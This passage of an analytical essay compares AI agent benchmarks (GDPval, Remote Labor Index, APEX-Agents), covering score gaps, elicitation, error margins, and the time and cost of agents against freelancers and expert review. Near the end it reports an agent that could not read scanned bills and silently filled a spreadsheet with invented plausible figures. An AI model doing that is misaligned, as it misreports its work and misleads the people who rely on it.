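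Many of the rejected projects fell far short of the standard. Scale Labs lists why earlier agents failed, and a project could fail for more than one reason. Of the failures, 45.6% were of poor quality, often like a child's work, 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early, and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. On GDPval, by contrast, experts thought that about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were good enough to use.

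The definition of success may matter more for APEX-Agents. Its tasks are shorter than GDPval's, yet GPT-5.2 scored only 23% on them. A model must get the facts right to meet the APEX-Agents rubrics, while on GDPval it only has to match a professional's work, which may contain mistakes. Making the APEX-Agents tasks harder may also have lowered the score.

The source of the tasks seems to matter mainly because of which tasks the testers left out. Tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with complete briefs, so clearer instructions cannot explain the gap. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out writing projects, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. If one-fifth of a wider index were writing projects and GPT-5.5 passed 80% of them, its overall score would rise from 6% to 21%, still far below 85%.

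The remaining difference is the kind of product. According to Brand and Burnham, GDPval's deliverables are typically Microsoft Office files, unlike the multimedia work in the Remote Labor Index. The best evidence that this matters comes from the index itself, where Scale Labs found that the agents' few successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The last two are the kind of work that makes up much of GDPval.

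In one project that agents failed, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures, in rose and yellow gold, of a new version of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier systems, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional, partly because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller could not use it. A flaw of that size in a sales report might not lower a model's score.

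One piece of evidence against this explanation is that GPT-5 did better on GDPval's "other" formats than on spreadsheets or plain text, so an unusual file type does not lower a score by itself. But the "other" category mixes different formats, and a task that takes a professional an afternoon may need less polish than a commissioned animation.

The kind of work therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, and the choice of projects for some of the rest. To test this directly, GDPval's graders could compare the GPT-5.5 and freelancer deliverables from the Remote Labor Index without knowing which is which. If GPT-5.5 still lost more than 90% of the comparisons, the grading method could not be the reason for the gap.

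Neither score is the share of economic work that GPT-5.5 can do, and a combined score depends on how common each kind of work is. If nine-tenths of digital work resembled GDPval and one-tenth resembled the Remote Labor Index, the weighted score would be 77%. With equal shares it would be 46%. The score would stay above 50% as long as less than about 44% of the work resembled the Remote Labor Index. Such work, which includes making 3D models and advertisements, probably makes up a smaller share of the economy's desk work than that. But both tests leave out work with clients, private data and company software, and no score exists for that work.

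### Whether longer projects are harder

The median project in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 11.5 hours, while the median public task in GDPval took the professional who wrote it 5 hours. GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer, so length may explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the freelancer took, the newest models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. GPT-5.5 did not pass many of the short projects, so length is not the problem.

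The team's explanation is that hours of human work are a poor measure of difficulty for an AI system when the work is so varied. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a game in real time is quick for a skilled person but beyond current models. Models can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours. The team therefore decided against time-horizon analysis, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, counted in human working time. That method works in coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for models.

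Project length could still affect the pass rate within each kind of work. Suppose an agent passes 4% of short 3D projects and no long ones, and 20% of short coding projects and 10% of long ones. If four-fifths of the short projects are 3D and four-fifths of the long ones are coding, the agent passes 7% of short projects and 8% of long ones. The overall pass rate barely changes with length, even though the agent does worse on longer projects of both kinds.

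The flat lines are also based on few successes. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects, so four equal groups sorted by project length would have averaged about four passes each. With so few, a pass rate that halved from the shortest group to the longest could easily go unnoticed. The three newest models together have 73 successes, which makes a steep decline unlikely, though a gentle one is still possible.

### How the setup moves GDPval scores

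Testers call the effort to get a model's best work elicitation, which includes giving it instructions, tools, time and repeated attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues measured some of its effect on GPT-5, which had been losing points for careless formatting. More than half of the PDFs it made contained black squares where characters failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors.

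The researchers wrote a longer prompt for all tasks. It told the model to convert each document into images, look at every page, fix any errors and repeat the checks. It also told the model to avoid unusual characters and needless length. The model then inspected its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%. The researchers also changed the scaffold so that GPT-5 could fetch web pages and attempt each task four times, with another copy of GPT-5 picking the best attempt.

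Patwardhan and colleagues attribute a rise of 5 percentage points in GPT-5's win rate to the prompt, with no change to the model. The rise is more than twice the difference in win rate between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Making four attempts could in theory have helped far more. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of matching the professional, at least one of the four would do so 86% of the time, and a perfect judge would always pick it. The actual gain was much smaller, so GPT-5 must tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time, or be bad at recognising its best attempt. Both are probably true to some degree.

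Scores also depend on a model's reasoning effort, meaning how long it works through a problem before answering. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did better at higher settings. The increase from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 to 83.0% for GPT-5.4 may therefore partly reflect a change in setting, because OpenAI states that it ran the newer model at a slightly higher one. However, Brand and Burnham list the GPT-5.2 score under the same top setting that GPT-5.4 used, so the settings may not have differed. Using more computation does not always help. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models for the hardest tasks, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat the ordinary version by 3 points, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1 and 2.6 points lower than their ordinary versions.

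Comparisons between companies' models are weaker still. In the 2025 tests, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its web application so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Opus 4.1's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore a difference between products, and some of it may come from the file feature rather than the model.

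Artificial Analysis gives every model the same scaffold in its own version of the test, which removes that problem but not all differences in effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. (A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.) Astra may be more efficient, or it may stop before it has polished the document, which would fit its weaker marks for presentation. In that case, a scaffold that made it check its pages might raise its rating.

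### How much of the Remote Labor Index's rise is setup

The Remote Labor Index team first tested agents under conditions that few freelancers would accept, and has since changed nearly all of those conditions.

| | First results, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each project | One hour | Up to 24 hours |
| Scaffold | Mostly the team's own setups, or a finished product such as Manus | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's |
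| Software | Few relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Checking | By the agent alone | A second AI agent reviews the work and asks for changes |

The agents in the July tests could also use a powerful graphics processor for rendering, and they had a larger budget for each project. They could operate programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

Brand and Burnham thought the original setup had held the models back. The desktop ran on Linux, and Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 have no Linux versions, so agents had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Another setup pushed agents towards particular AI tools for making images and video. Videos that agents made with Veo had that tool's faults, including garbled lettering, so the agents' scores partly reflected the quality of Veo.

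The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. No model has published scores under both the first setup and the July one, which would separate the two effects, but some comparisons are less confounded than others.

More time and software did not by themselves produce a large gain. The best system in the first tests passed six projects. Brand and Burnham report that the team extended the time limit and installed more programs before testing Opus 4.5, which passed nine. Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork scaffold, passed ten.

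Better models clearly account for some of the rise. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both Anthropic models, ran in Claude Code with the same software, time limit and AI reviewer. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. The main known difference in setup was the budget, which was three times as high for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. Most of the increase therefore came from the better model.

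The score doubled from 10 projects to 20 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but this gain is harder to interpret because the model and the setup changed together. The Center for AI Safety found the AI reviewer especially useful, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but did not publish how many projects the reviewer added to the score. The simplest way to separate the effect of the setup from that of the model would be to run Opus 4.6 again in the July setup. At the original 11.4 minutes per project, three evaluators would need about 137 hours in total to grade all 240 projects, not counting the cost of running the agent.

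Better conditions do not make the newer scores less valid. A freelancer also has proper software, days to work and a chance to check the result before sending it. A test for AGI should give the agent at least as much, because the definitions concern what a system can do. None of the additions involves a person, so they do not conflict with the charter's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous". They only make the trend less reliable. Extending the line from 2.5% to 15.8% assumes that the setup will keep improving as fast as it did in the first year, but raising the 24-hour limit another 24-fold would have little effect.

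The agent's setup could also be lowering scores on APEX-Agents. The benchmark's scaffold gives the model 79 tools and requires it to choose which ones to keep available. Brand and Burnham note that many of these tools only repackage common Python programs that models can already use. They suspect that a plain coding scaffold such as Claude Code would get better results.

### How precise the scores are

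Scale Labs gives no margin of error for the automation rate, but a standard formula supplies one. If the 240 projects are a random sample of a larger body of freelance work, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of projects. For Fable 5, *p* is 0.158 and *n* is 240, which gives a margin of 4.6 percentage points, so its pass rate on similar projects could plausibly be between 11% and 20%. The margins for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are 3.5 and 3.1 points.

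Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, and so could the whole rise from six projects to ten between October 2025 and February 2026. The Decoder points out that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below much older systems, but the difference between its three projects and the first leader's six means very little.

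The real uncertainty is larger because the sample isn't random, as the section on collecting tasks explained, and because of grading mistakes and the luck of a single run. Near the bottom of the scale, the team therefore also ranks agents by comparing their deliverables with each other, since two agents may fail the same project by very different amounts.

GDPval's margin of error is harder to calculate because the graders compared several attempts at each task, and those comparisons aren't independent. A model that lacks the knowledge for a task will probably lose all nine of its comparisons on it. On a score of 84.9%, the margin would be 1.6 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent. It would be 4.7 points if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way, since there would then be only 220 independent results. The actual margin is between the two, assuming that OpenAI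 still makes as many comparisons as in the original paper. GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 may therefore be noise, but its lead of 17.6 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be noise.

Scores for single occupations are nearly useless. Patwardhan and colleagues published a chart of them, but each occupation has only five public tasks. Suppose a model's work is at least as good as the professional's on 85% of tasks in every occupation, and each task is scored as pass or fail. By chance, the model would still pass three or fewer of the five tasks in about seven of the 44 occupations, and the chart would make it look weaker in those seven. A model with only a 50% chance of passing each task would get a perfect score in one or two occupations.

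Sector scores are a little more reliable because most sectors have 25 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but the margin of error for a sector score near 50% is about 20 points.

GDPval's full set has 30 tasks per occupation, which would reduce the margin of error for a single occupation to about 13 points at a score of 85%. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 50 tasks per occupation, or 2,200 in all, ten times as many as in the gold subset.

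## Time and cost when an expert checks the model's work

A win rate measures quality but not time or cost. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, it said the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It also warned that these figures cover only the models' running time and fees, not the time and cost of people overseeing, correcting and using the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues included an expert checking every deliverable and redoing the bad ones, most of the advantage disappeared.

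### The formulas

The calculation starts from average times and costs for the 220 public tasks.

| Quantity | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An expert does the task (*H*) | 404 minutes | $361 |
| An expert reviews the model's deliverable (*R*) | 109 minutes | $86 |
| GPT-5 does the task (*M*) | about 4.5 minutes | about $0.76 |

The task writers reported their own hours, and other experts in the occupation checked those hours. Review time comes from software that recorded how long graders took the first time they saw a task. Both costs are hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage. The figures in the GPT-5 row are the expert's figures divided by the published ratios.

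Patwardhan and colleagues compare the expert working alone with three ways of using a model. The letter *w* stands for the model's win rate.

1. Nobody checks the work. The model is faster by a factor of *H* ÷ *M*, which they call the naive ratio.
2. The expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result is not good enough. On average this takes *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.
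3. The expert keeps asking for new drafts, reviews each one, and does the task alone after *n* failures. On average this takes (*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*) ÷ *w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* × *H*. If the expert never gives up, it comes to (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, because a model that succeeds with probability *w* needs 1 ÷ *w* drafts on average.

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, one checked try takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. This is 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12 times as fast as the expert working without the model, and saves about 44 minutes per task. In the table, which covers all four models, a number below 1 means that using the model made the work slower or more expensive.

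| Model | Win rate | Unchecked (time / cost) | One checked try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 1.28 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |

The ratio without expert checking gets worse from one model to the next, while the ratios with checking improve. GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest of the four models, but it was the only one that took more of the expert's time than it saved.

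### The break-even win rate

Using a model saves time if *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H* is less than *H*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*w* > (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*

For GPT-5, the break-even win rate is 28% for time (113.5 ÷ 404) and 24% for cost (86.76 ÷ 361). The same thresholds apply to repeated tries, so retrying increases the savings when the win rate is above the threshold and the losses when it is below.

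GPT-4o was far below the threshold. The expert spent 110 minutes obtaining and reviewing each draft, and one draft in eight was good enough to save the 404 minutes the expert needed to do the task alone. This saved about 50 minutes per task on average, so tasks took an average of an hour longer with the model than without it. An expert who kept asking until a draft was good enough would have reviewed eight drafts on average, spending almost 15 hours on a task they could do alone in under seven.

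Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often graders rate the model's deliverable "better" than the human's, but the numbers they use include ties. Their calculation uses 39.0% for GPT-5, close to the 38.8% wins-or-ties rate that OpenAI later reported, while its share of clear wins was 35.5%. Including ties makes sense because an expert has no reason to redo a draft that is as good as their own. If only clear wins counted, GPT-5's speed-up from one checked try would fall from 1.12 to 1.08.

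### The result at a win rate of 84.9%

OpenAI has not published time and cost ratios with expert checking for GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. Putting that rate into the formulas and keeping GPT-5's values for the other inputs gives an estimate.

| | One checked try (time / cost) | Repeated tries (time / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, win rate 39.0% | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |
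| Win rate 84.9%, other inputs unchanged | 2.3 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 3.5 |
| Win rate 100%, other inputs unchanged | 3.6 / 4.2 | 3.6 / 4.2 |

A model that always matched the expert would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its output. If GPT-5 were free and instant, the speed-up from trying it once would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14, whereas halving the review time would raise it to 1.32.

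A 109-minute review takes more than a quarter of the time the task takes. The rule for rating subtasks described at the start lets a person "briefly check" the output, which would hardly allow a review this long. If the charter's "highly autonomous" excludes this much checking, the unchecked ratio is the relevant one, but then someone has to accept the model's output, including its failures.

The model's own time is also no longer negligible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as the experts, at less than 1% of the cost, while GPT-5 had been 90 times as fast. If the experts still average 404 minutes per task, GPT-5.2 may take up to 37. Newer models do not always take longer, though. In a simulation of computer-use tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

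A half-hour wait for the model delays the finished work, but the expert can do something else in the meantime. An estimate of the labour a model saves should therefore leave the waiting time, *M*, out of the time formula, while an estimate of how long a client waits for a report should include it.

### How much the inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the speed-up from a single checked try.

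| Change | Win rate 39% | Win rate 84.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| Experts take 326 minutes, not 404 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| Experts take 569 minutes, not 404 | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 3.4 |
| The model takes 37 minutes | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| Human work also gets a 109-minute review | 1.20 | 2.7 |

The 326-minute figure applies if GDPval's experts overestimated their hours as much as the experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks did. The 569 minutes come from the GDPval paper, which also gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours. GPT-5 saves time in every row, but in two of them the saving is only 3% or 4%, which is too small to rely on when the inputs are this rough.

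Patwardhan and colleagues favour the human expert in two ways. They don't count any review of the expert's work, though they note that review by the expert or a supervisor would be common in practice. They also assume that the expert's own version is always good enough.

GDPval's experienced experts would probably charge more than the median wage, but a higher wage raises the cost of doing the task and the cost of reviewing it in the same proportion, so the ratio of review cost to task cost hardly changes. The ratio rises if the reviewer earns more than the person who would otherwise do the work. If a law firm's partner reviews the model's draft at twice the pay of the associate who would otherwise write it, the win rate needed to break even on cost doubles to 48%. GPT-5 would then make the work more expensive, while a model with a win rate of 84.9% would still make it 1.6 times cheaper.

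The 109 minutes may not be the right figure for review either. The graders also read the human's deliverable and wrote down reasons for their choice, which a supervisor checking a single draft would not have to do. They were new to each task, while an expert who rejects a draft and then does the task can reuse what they learned from the files, and perhaps parts of the draft. The figure also averages over good and bad drafts, though an expert can reject an empty file in a minute. If experts took 20 minutes to reject a GPT-4o draft and 109 to accept one, GPT-4o would have sped them up by about 5% instead of slowing them down.

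The acceptance standard matters more than any of these factors. Under the formula, the expert completely redoes every draft that lost to the human's, but experts later judged about 71% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be usable or better than the human's. If a company needed only adequate work and the expert redid just the 18% or so of deliverables that were unfit for use, GPT-5's speed-up would be 2.2 instead of 1.12.

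The formula also multiplies an average win rate by an average task length. But models win less often on longer tasks, so more of their failures are on the tasks that take longest to redo. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 50% of them, and the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

### Retries and mistakes in review

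The figures for repeated tries are the most optimistic in the paper, because they treat each new draft as an independent chance of success. The experiment with four attempts per task suggested that GPT-5 tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks. In the extreme case, it would always succeed on 39% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, so a second try would never help and would add another review to every failed task. In that case, an expert who allowed two tries would take 429 minutes on average, longer than working alone.

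Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula underrates the model in this respect, because an expert who sees what went wrong can change the prompt, so later drafts should be better, and because reviewing gets quicker with practice. The truth is probably between the two views, and the difference matters less for better models, which need fewer retries. At a win rate of 84.9%, a useless second try would lower the speed-up only from 2.3 to 2.1.

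The formula also holds only if the reviewer judges every draft correctly. If GDPval's graders pick the better of two deliverables about 82% of the time, as their rate of agreement implies, a reviewer might misjudge 18% of drafts. GPT-5's speed-up would then rise from 1.12 to 1.17 because the expert would accept some drafts that should have been redone, and about a quarter of the accepted drafts would be worse than the expert's own work. A speed-up measured without checking the quality of accepted drafts can therefore come partly from careless review.

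For a model with a win rate of 84.9%, the same error rate would lower the speed-up from 2.3 to 1.8, because most of the reviewer's errors would be rejections of good drafts. Real reviewers may do better or worse than 82%. They see one draft, without an expert's version to show what is missing.

### What a serious error may cost

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Adding it takes three more quantities: *e*, the share of deliverables with such an error, *m*, the chance that the reviewer misses it, and *L*, the loss when that happens. The expected loss per task is *e* × *m* × *L*. The saving per task from one checked try is *w* × *H* − *M* − *R*, in dollars, so it disappears when:

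*L* = (*w* × *H* − *M* − *R*) ÷ (*e* × *m*)

GPT-5 saves $54 per task, and its *e* is about 1.8%, based on the experts' severity ratings. Nobody has published such ratings for GPT-5.5, so the last column of the table uses GPT-5's share, with 3% of losses assumed to be catastrophic.

| | GPT-5 | Win rate 84.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per task before errors | $54 | $220 |
| Deliverables with a catastrophic error | 1.8% | 0.45% (assumed) |
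| Loss per error that cancels the saving, if review misses all of them | about $3,000 | about $48,500 |
| The same, if review misses one in ten | about $30,000 | about $485,000 |

These thresholds are averages over occupations with very different stakes. An insult to a customer, which Patwardhan and colleagues also class as catastrophic, would rarely cost $30,000, but a wrong diagnosis could cost far more. GPT-5 might therefore save money in concierge work and lose money in a clinic, even with the same win rate and reviewer. The comparison should also subtract professionals' own errors.

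An expert can lower *m* by reviewing for longer, at about $8 for every ten minutes. If a missed error costs $100,000 and the reviewer misses one in ten, GPT-5's expected loss is about $183 per task. An extra half-hour of review that halved the misses would cut that loss by $91 and cost $24. The extra review is worth doing, but the remaining expected loss is still more than the $54 saving. High-stakes work should therefore get more review time than GDPval's average, which makes the speed-up smaller.

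Review before use also works only if the model just produces a draft, because an agent that sends emails or changes records can do damage before anyone looks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks and counted harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks at a cost of about 36 cents per task, compared with a 43% completion rate for the best agent in 2024. It caused a harmful side effect in 1.9% of the tasks. If each task saved $5 of a clerk's time, the saving would vanish once the average harmful action cost more than about $244. The cost of a misdirected email could be far below or far above that amount, depending on whether it contained a lunch invitation or a payroll file.

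### Measured comparisons of agents and workers

All the checked ratios above are calculations, because OpenAI did not time experts working with a model. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three Upwork freelancers for each task and used software to capture their clicks, keystrokes and screens. The four agent setups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with two different models. Programs checked each result against intermediate and final requirements.

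On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, 10 to 26 times as much as OpenHands, which cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues could not estimate the other agents' costs in the same way. The agents' speed and cost advantages are much smaller than the ones OpenAI reported for GPT-5, which was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, probably because the tasks were shorter and the agents took dozens of steps in a working computer environment. The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

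Wang and colleagues did not measure the time needed to check the agents' work. The tasks are so cheap that little can be spent on checking before the savings disappear. If an agent that cost $2.39 succeeded half of the time, checking would have to cost less than about $10 per task for the agent to save money.

Some of the agents' failures would also be hard to notice. One task was to extract data from scanned bills, and an agent that could not read them put plausible invented numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. A reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the figures with the bills, which is a large part of the original job.

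The freelancers in the study could use any tools they liked, so it also provides some evidence on people who work with AI. Those who asked an AI tool for help with a particular step worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging the result. Similarly, in the calculation for GPT-4o, trying the model once and checking its output made the expert take 15% longer.

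The slowdown is weak evidence, however. About a quarter of the 48 recordings show people using AI tools, and three-quarters of those people used them only for particular steps, which leaves about three who handed over the whole task. Wang and colleagues point out that these people may also have been less skilled, and so slower anyway.

Their other experiment suggests a better way to divide the work than the GDPval formulas, in which the model does all of a task or none of it. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This help takes a few minutes and avoids a full redo, but one task doesn't show how often it would work.

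*Tendem* (2026) compares freelancers on Upwork with Tendem, a commercial service in which people check and complete an AI agent's work at set points. The median job took 16.5 hours on Tendem and 35.0 on Upwork, including the time to find a worker. Reviewers rated 74.5% of Tendem's results as good, compared with 53.2% of the freelancers'. The comparison appears to come from the company behind the service, so it needs independent confirmation.

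A speed-up of about 2.1 is close to the 2.3 calculated for a model with a win rate of 84.9%, but GDPval's formula counts working time, while much of the 35 hours may be waiting. Tendem's median price was also lower than Upwork's, but its average price was higher because a few difficult jobs needed a lot of human work.

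## Comparing an agent's price with a freelancer's

GDPval estimates human costs from median wages, but each project in the Remote Labor Index has a price reported by its freelancer, usually the fee a client paid. The 240 prices total $143,991, with a mean of about $600 and a median of $200. (*Remote Labor Index* gives the mean as $633, which would fit about 228 projects.) A tester can therefore compare an agent's bill with the market price of the same job.

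### Dollars earned and autoflation

*Remote Labor Index* defines two monetary measures. The first, dollars earned, is the sum of the freelancers' prices for the projects an agent completed successfully. The table shows the October 2025 results, with the number of accepted projects calculated from the automation rates.

| Agent | Accepted projects | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars | Average price of an accepted project |
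|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Each agent's share of the dollars is less than half its share of the projects, because the agents succeeded mostly on cheap jobs. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had the same automation rate, but Sonnet earned about 50% more. Each succeeded on five projects, so one expensive job could explain the difference.

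Dollars earned leaves out what the agent cost to run. The second measure, autoflation, includes it. It is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when each one goes to the cheapest worker who can do it, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful cost for each project) ÷ (sum of the freelancers' prices)

If no agent completes a project, the project's lowest cost is the freelancer's price. Suppose freelancers charge $50, $200 and $1,000 for three projects. Agent A does the first for $10. Agent B does the first for $20 and the second for $30, and neither can do the third. The bundle now costs $10 + $30 + $1,000 = $1,040 instead of $1,250, so autoflation is about 17%.

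Scale Labs' leaderboard uses a different measure, cost savings, which averages one agent's percentage saving over all projects. In the example, agent B saves 60%, 85% and 0%, an average of 48%, but using B alone would cut the total bill by only 16%. Cost savings gives a $50 logo as much weight as a $10,000 animation, so it will be much higher than autoflation as long as agents do best on small jobs.

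The published values of autoflation are in a chart, and the text describes them only as close to the floor, but dollars earned gives upper and lower limits. The agents in the table and a second GPT-5 setup, which made $858, earned $6,626 in total, so autoflation in October 2025 was at most 4.6%, even if no two agents succeeded on the same project. It was at least 1.1% if Manus stayed within the $30 per project that Scale Labs allowed at launch.

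Wrongly accepting an agent's version of the most expensive project, which cost over $10,000, would add almost 7 percentage points to this measure. This is one reason the team rechecks every deliverable that evaluators accept.

Autoflation also leaves out the cost of failed runs. The formula gives a failed run an infinite cost, so it uses the freelancer's usual price for that project. A real client would have paid for the failed run as well.

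### The cost of an accepted project

Counting the failures is simple if the average cost of a run is known:

cost per accepted project = average cost of a run ÷ automation rate

In its July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety set a maximum budget per project of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It has not published the average amount spent, so the maximum gives only an upper bound on an agent's average cost per project.

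| Agent | Budget per project | Automation rate | Cost per accepted project, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |

The better model may therefore cost more per finished project. If every run used its whole budget, Fable 5 cost $24,000 more than Opus 4.8 for 18 more successes, or $1,333 per extra success.

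The true costs are probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose the budgets so that not too many runs would reach them. If the average run used a third of its budget, an accepted project would cost about $316 with Fable 5 and $200 with Opus 4.8. The median freelance price is also $200, so whether agents match freelancers on cost depends on how much of its budget the average run uses, which nobody has published.

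The upper bound also leaves out the time a client would spend finding an acceptable project. On average, a client would have to review more than six of Fable 5's deliverables to find one good enough. At the 11.4 minutes evaluators took for each, that is 72 minutes, or $72 for a client whose time is worth $60 an hour. A client would probably need longer, since the evaluators could compare each deliverable with the freelancer's finished work.

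Freelancers fail too, and the index includes only work that they completed. In the *Tendem* comparison, which may be biased against Upwork, reviewers rated just over half of the freelancers' results as good. At that rate, $200 jobs would cost about $376 per good result.

Suppose a client tries the agent on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. Leaving review aside, this saves money if

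automation rate × average price of the accepted projects > average cost of a run

To save money, an average Fable 5 run would have to cost less than $95 if the freelancers' price for the accepted projects averaged $600, as it did for the whole set, or less than $45 if it averaged $287, as it did for the projects Manus completed. The Center for AI Safety's July announcement doesn't include the dollars Fable 5 earned, so the correct average is unknown.

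A client can use the agent only for the kinds of jobs it does well. If Fable 5 passed 60% of jobs of one kind, such as separating vocals from music, the cost per accepted project of that kind would be at most $250. The average cost over all 240 projects is therefore a poor guide for a client who knows what agents are good at.

### Whether outperforming people includes being cheaper

An agent can match a freelancer's quality and still cost more. The two projects that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed were priced at $105 on average, so an agent that spent $150 on each would have cost more than the freelancers. In a more extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, et al., 2025), an MIT study, cites this as an example of how expensive state-of-the-art results can be.

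Agents more often fail on quality than on price. Manus cost at most $30 on jobs with a median price of $200, but evaluators rejected 97.5% of its work. Models can't do some work acceptably at any price. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for an employee.

The charter mentions no price, but there are good reasons to read one into "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agent that charges $950 for a $200 job adds no economic value beyond what a person already offers. The comparison is also unfair if the agent has a larger budget, because for $950 the client could hire a more experienced freelancer, or hire several and pick the best result. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, improved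 only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

The main argument against including price is that it doesn't measure a system's ability. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 about 20% below Fable 5.1 per token, and sells a faster mode of the same model at double the price. If AGI had to match freelancers on price, a discount could make a model qualify, and switching to the fast mode could disqualify it. Freelancers in one country may also charge several times as much as those in another, so the same system could pass in Zurich and fail in Nairobi.

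Morris and colleagues want levels of AGI to describe what a system could do, whether or not anyone employs it, and the same reasoning would exclude price from the definition. A system that could do most work at ten times the cost of human labor would also matter a great deal for safety, because its owner might be willing to pay.

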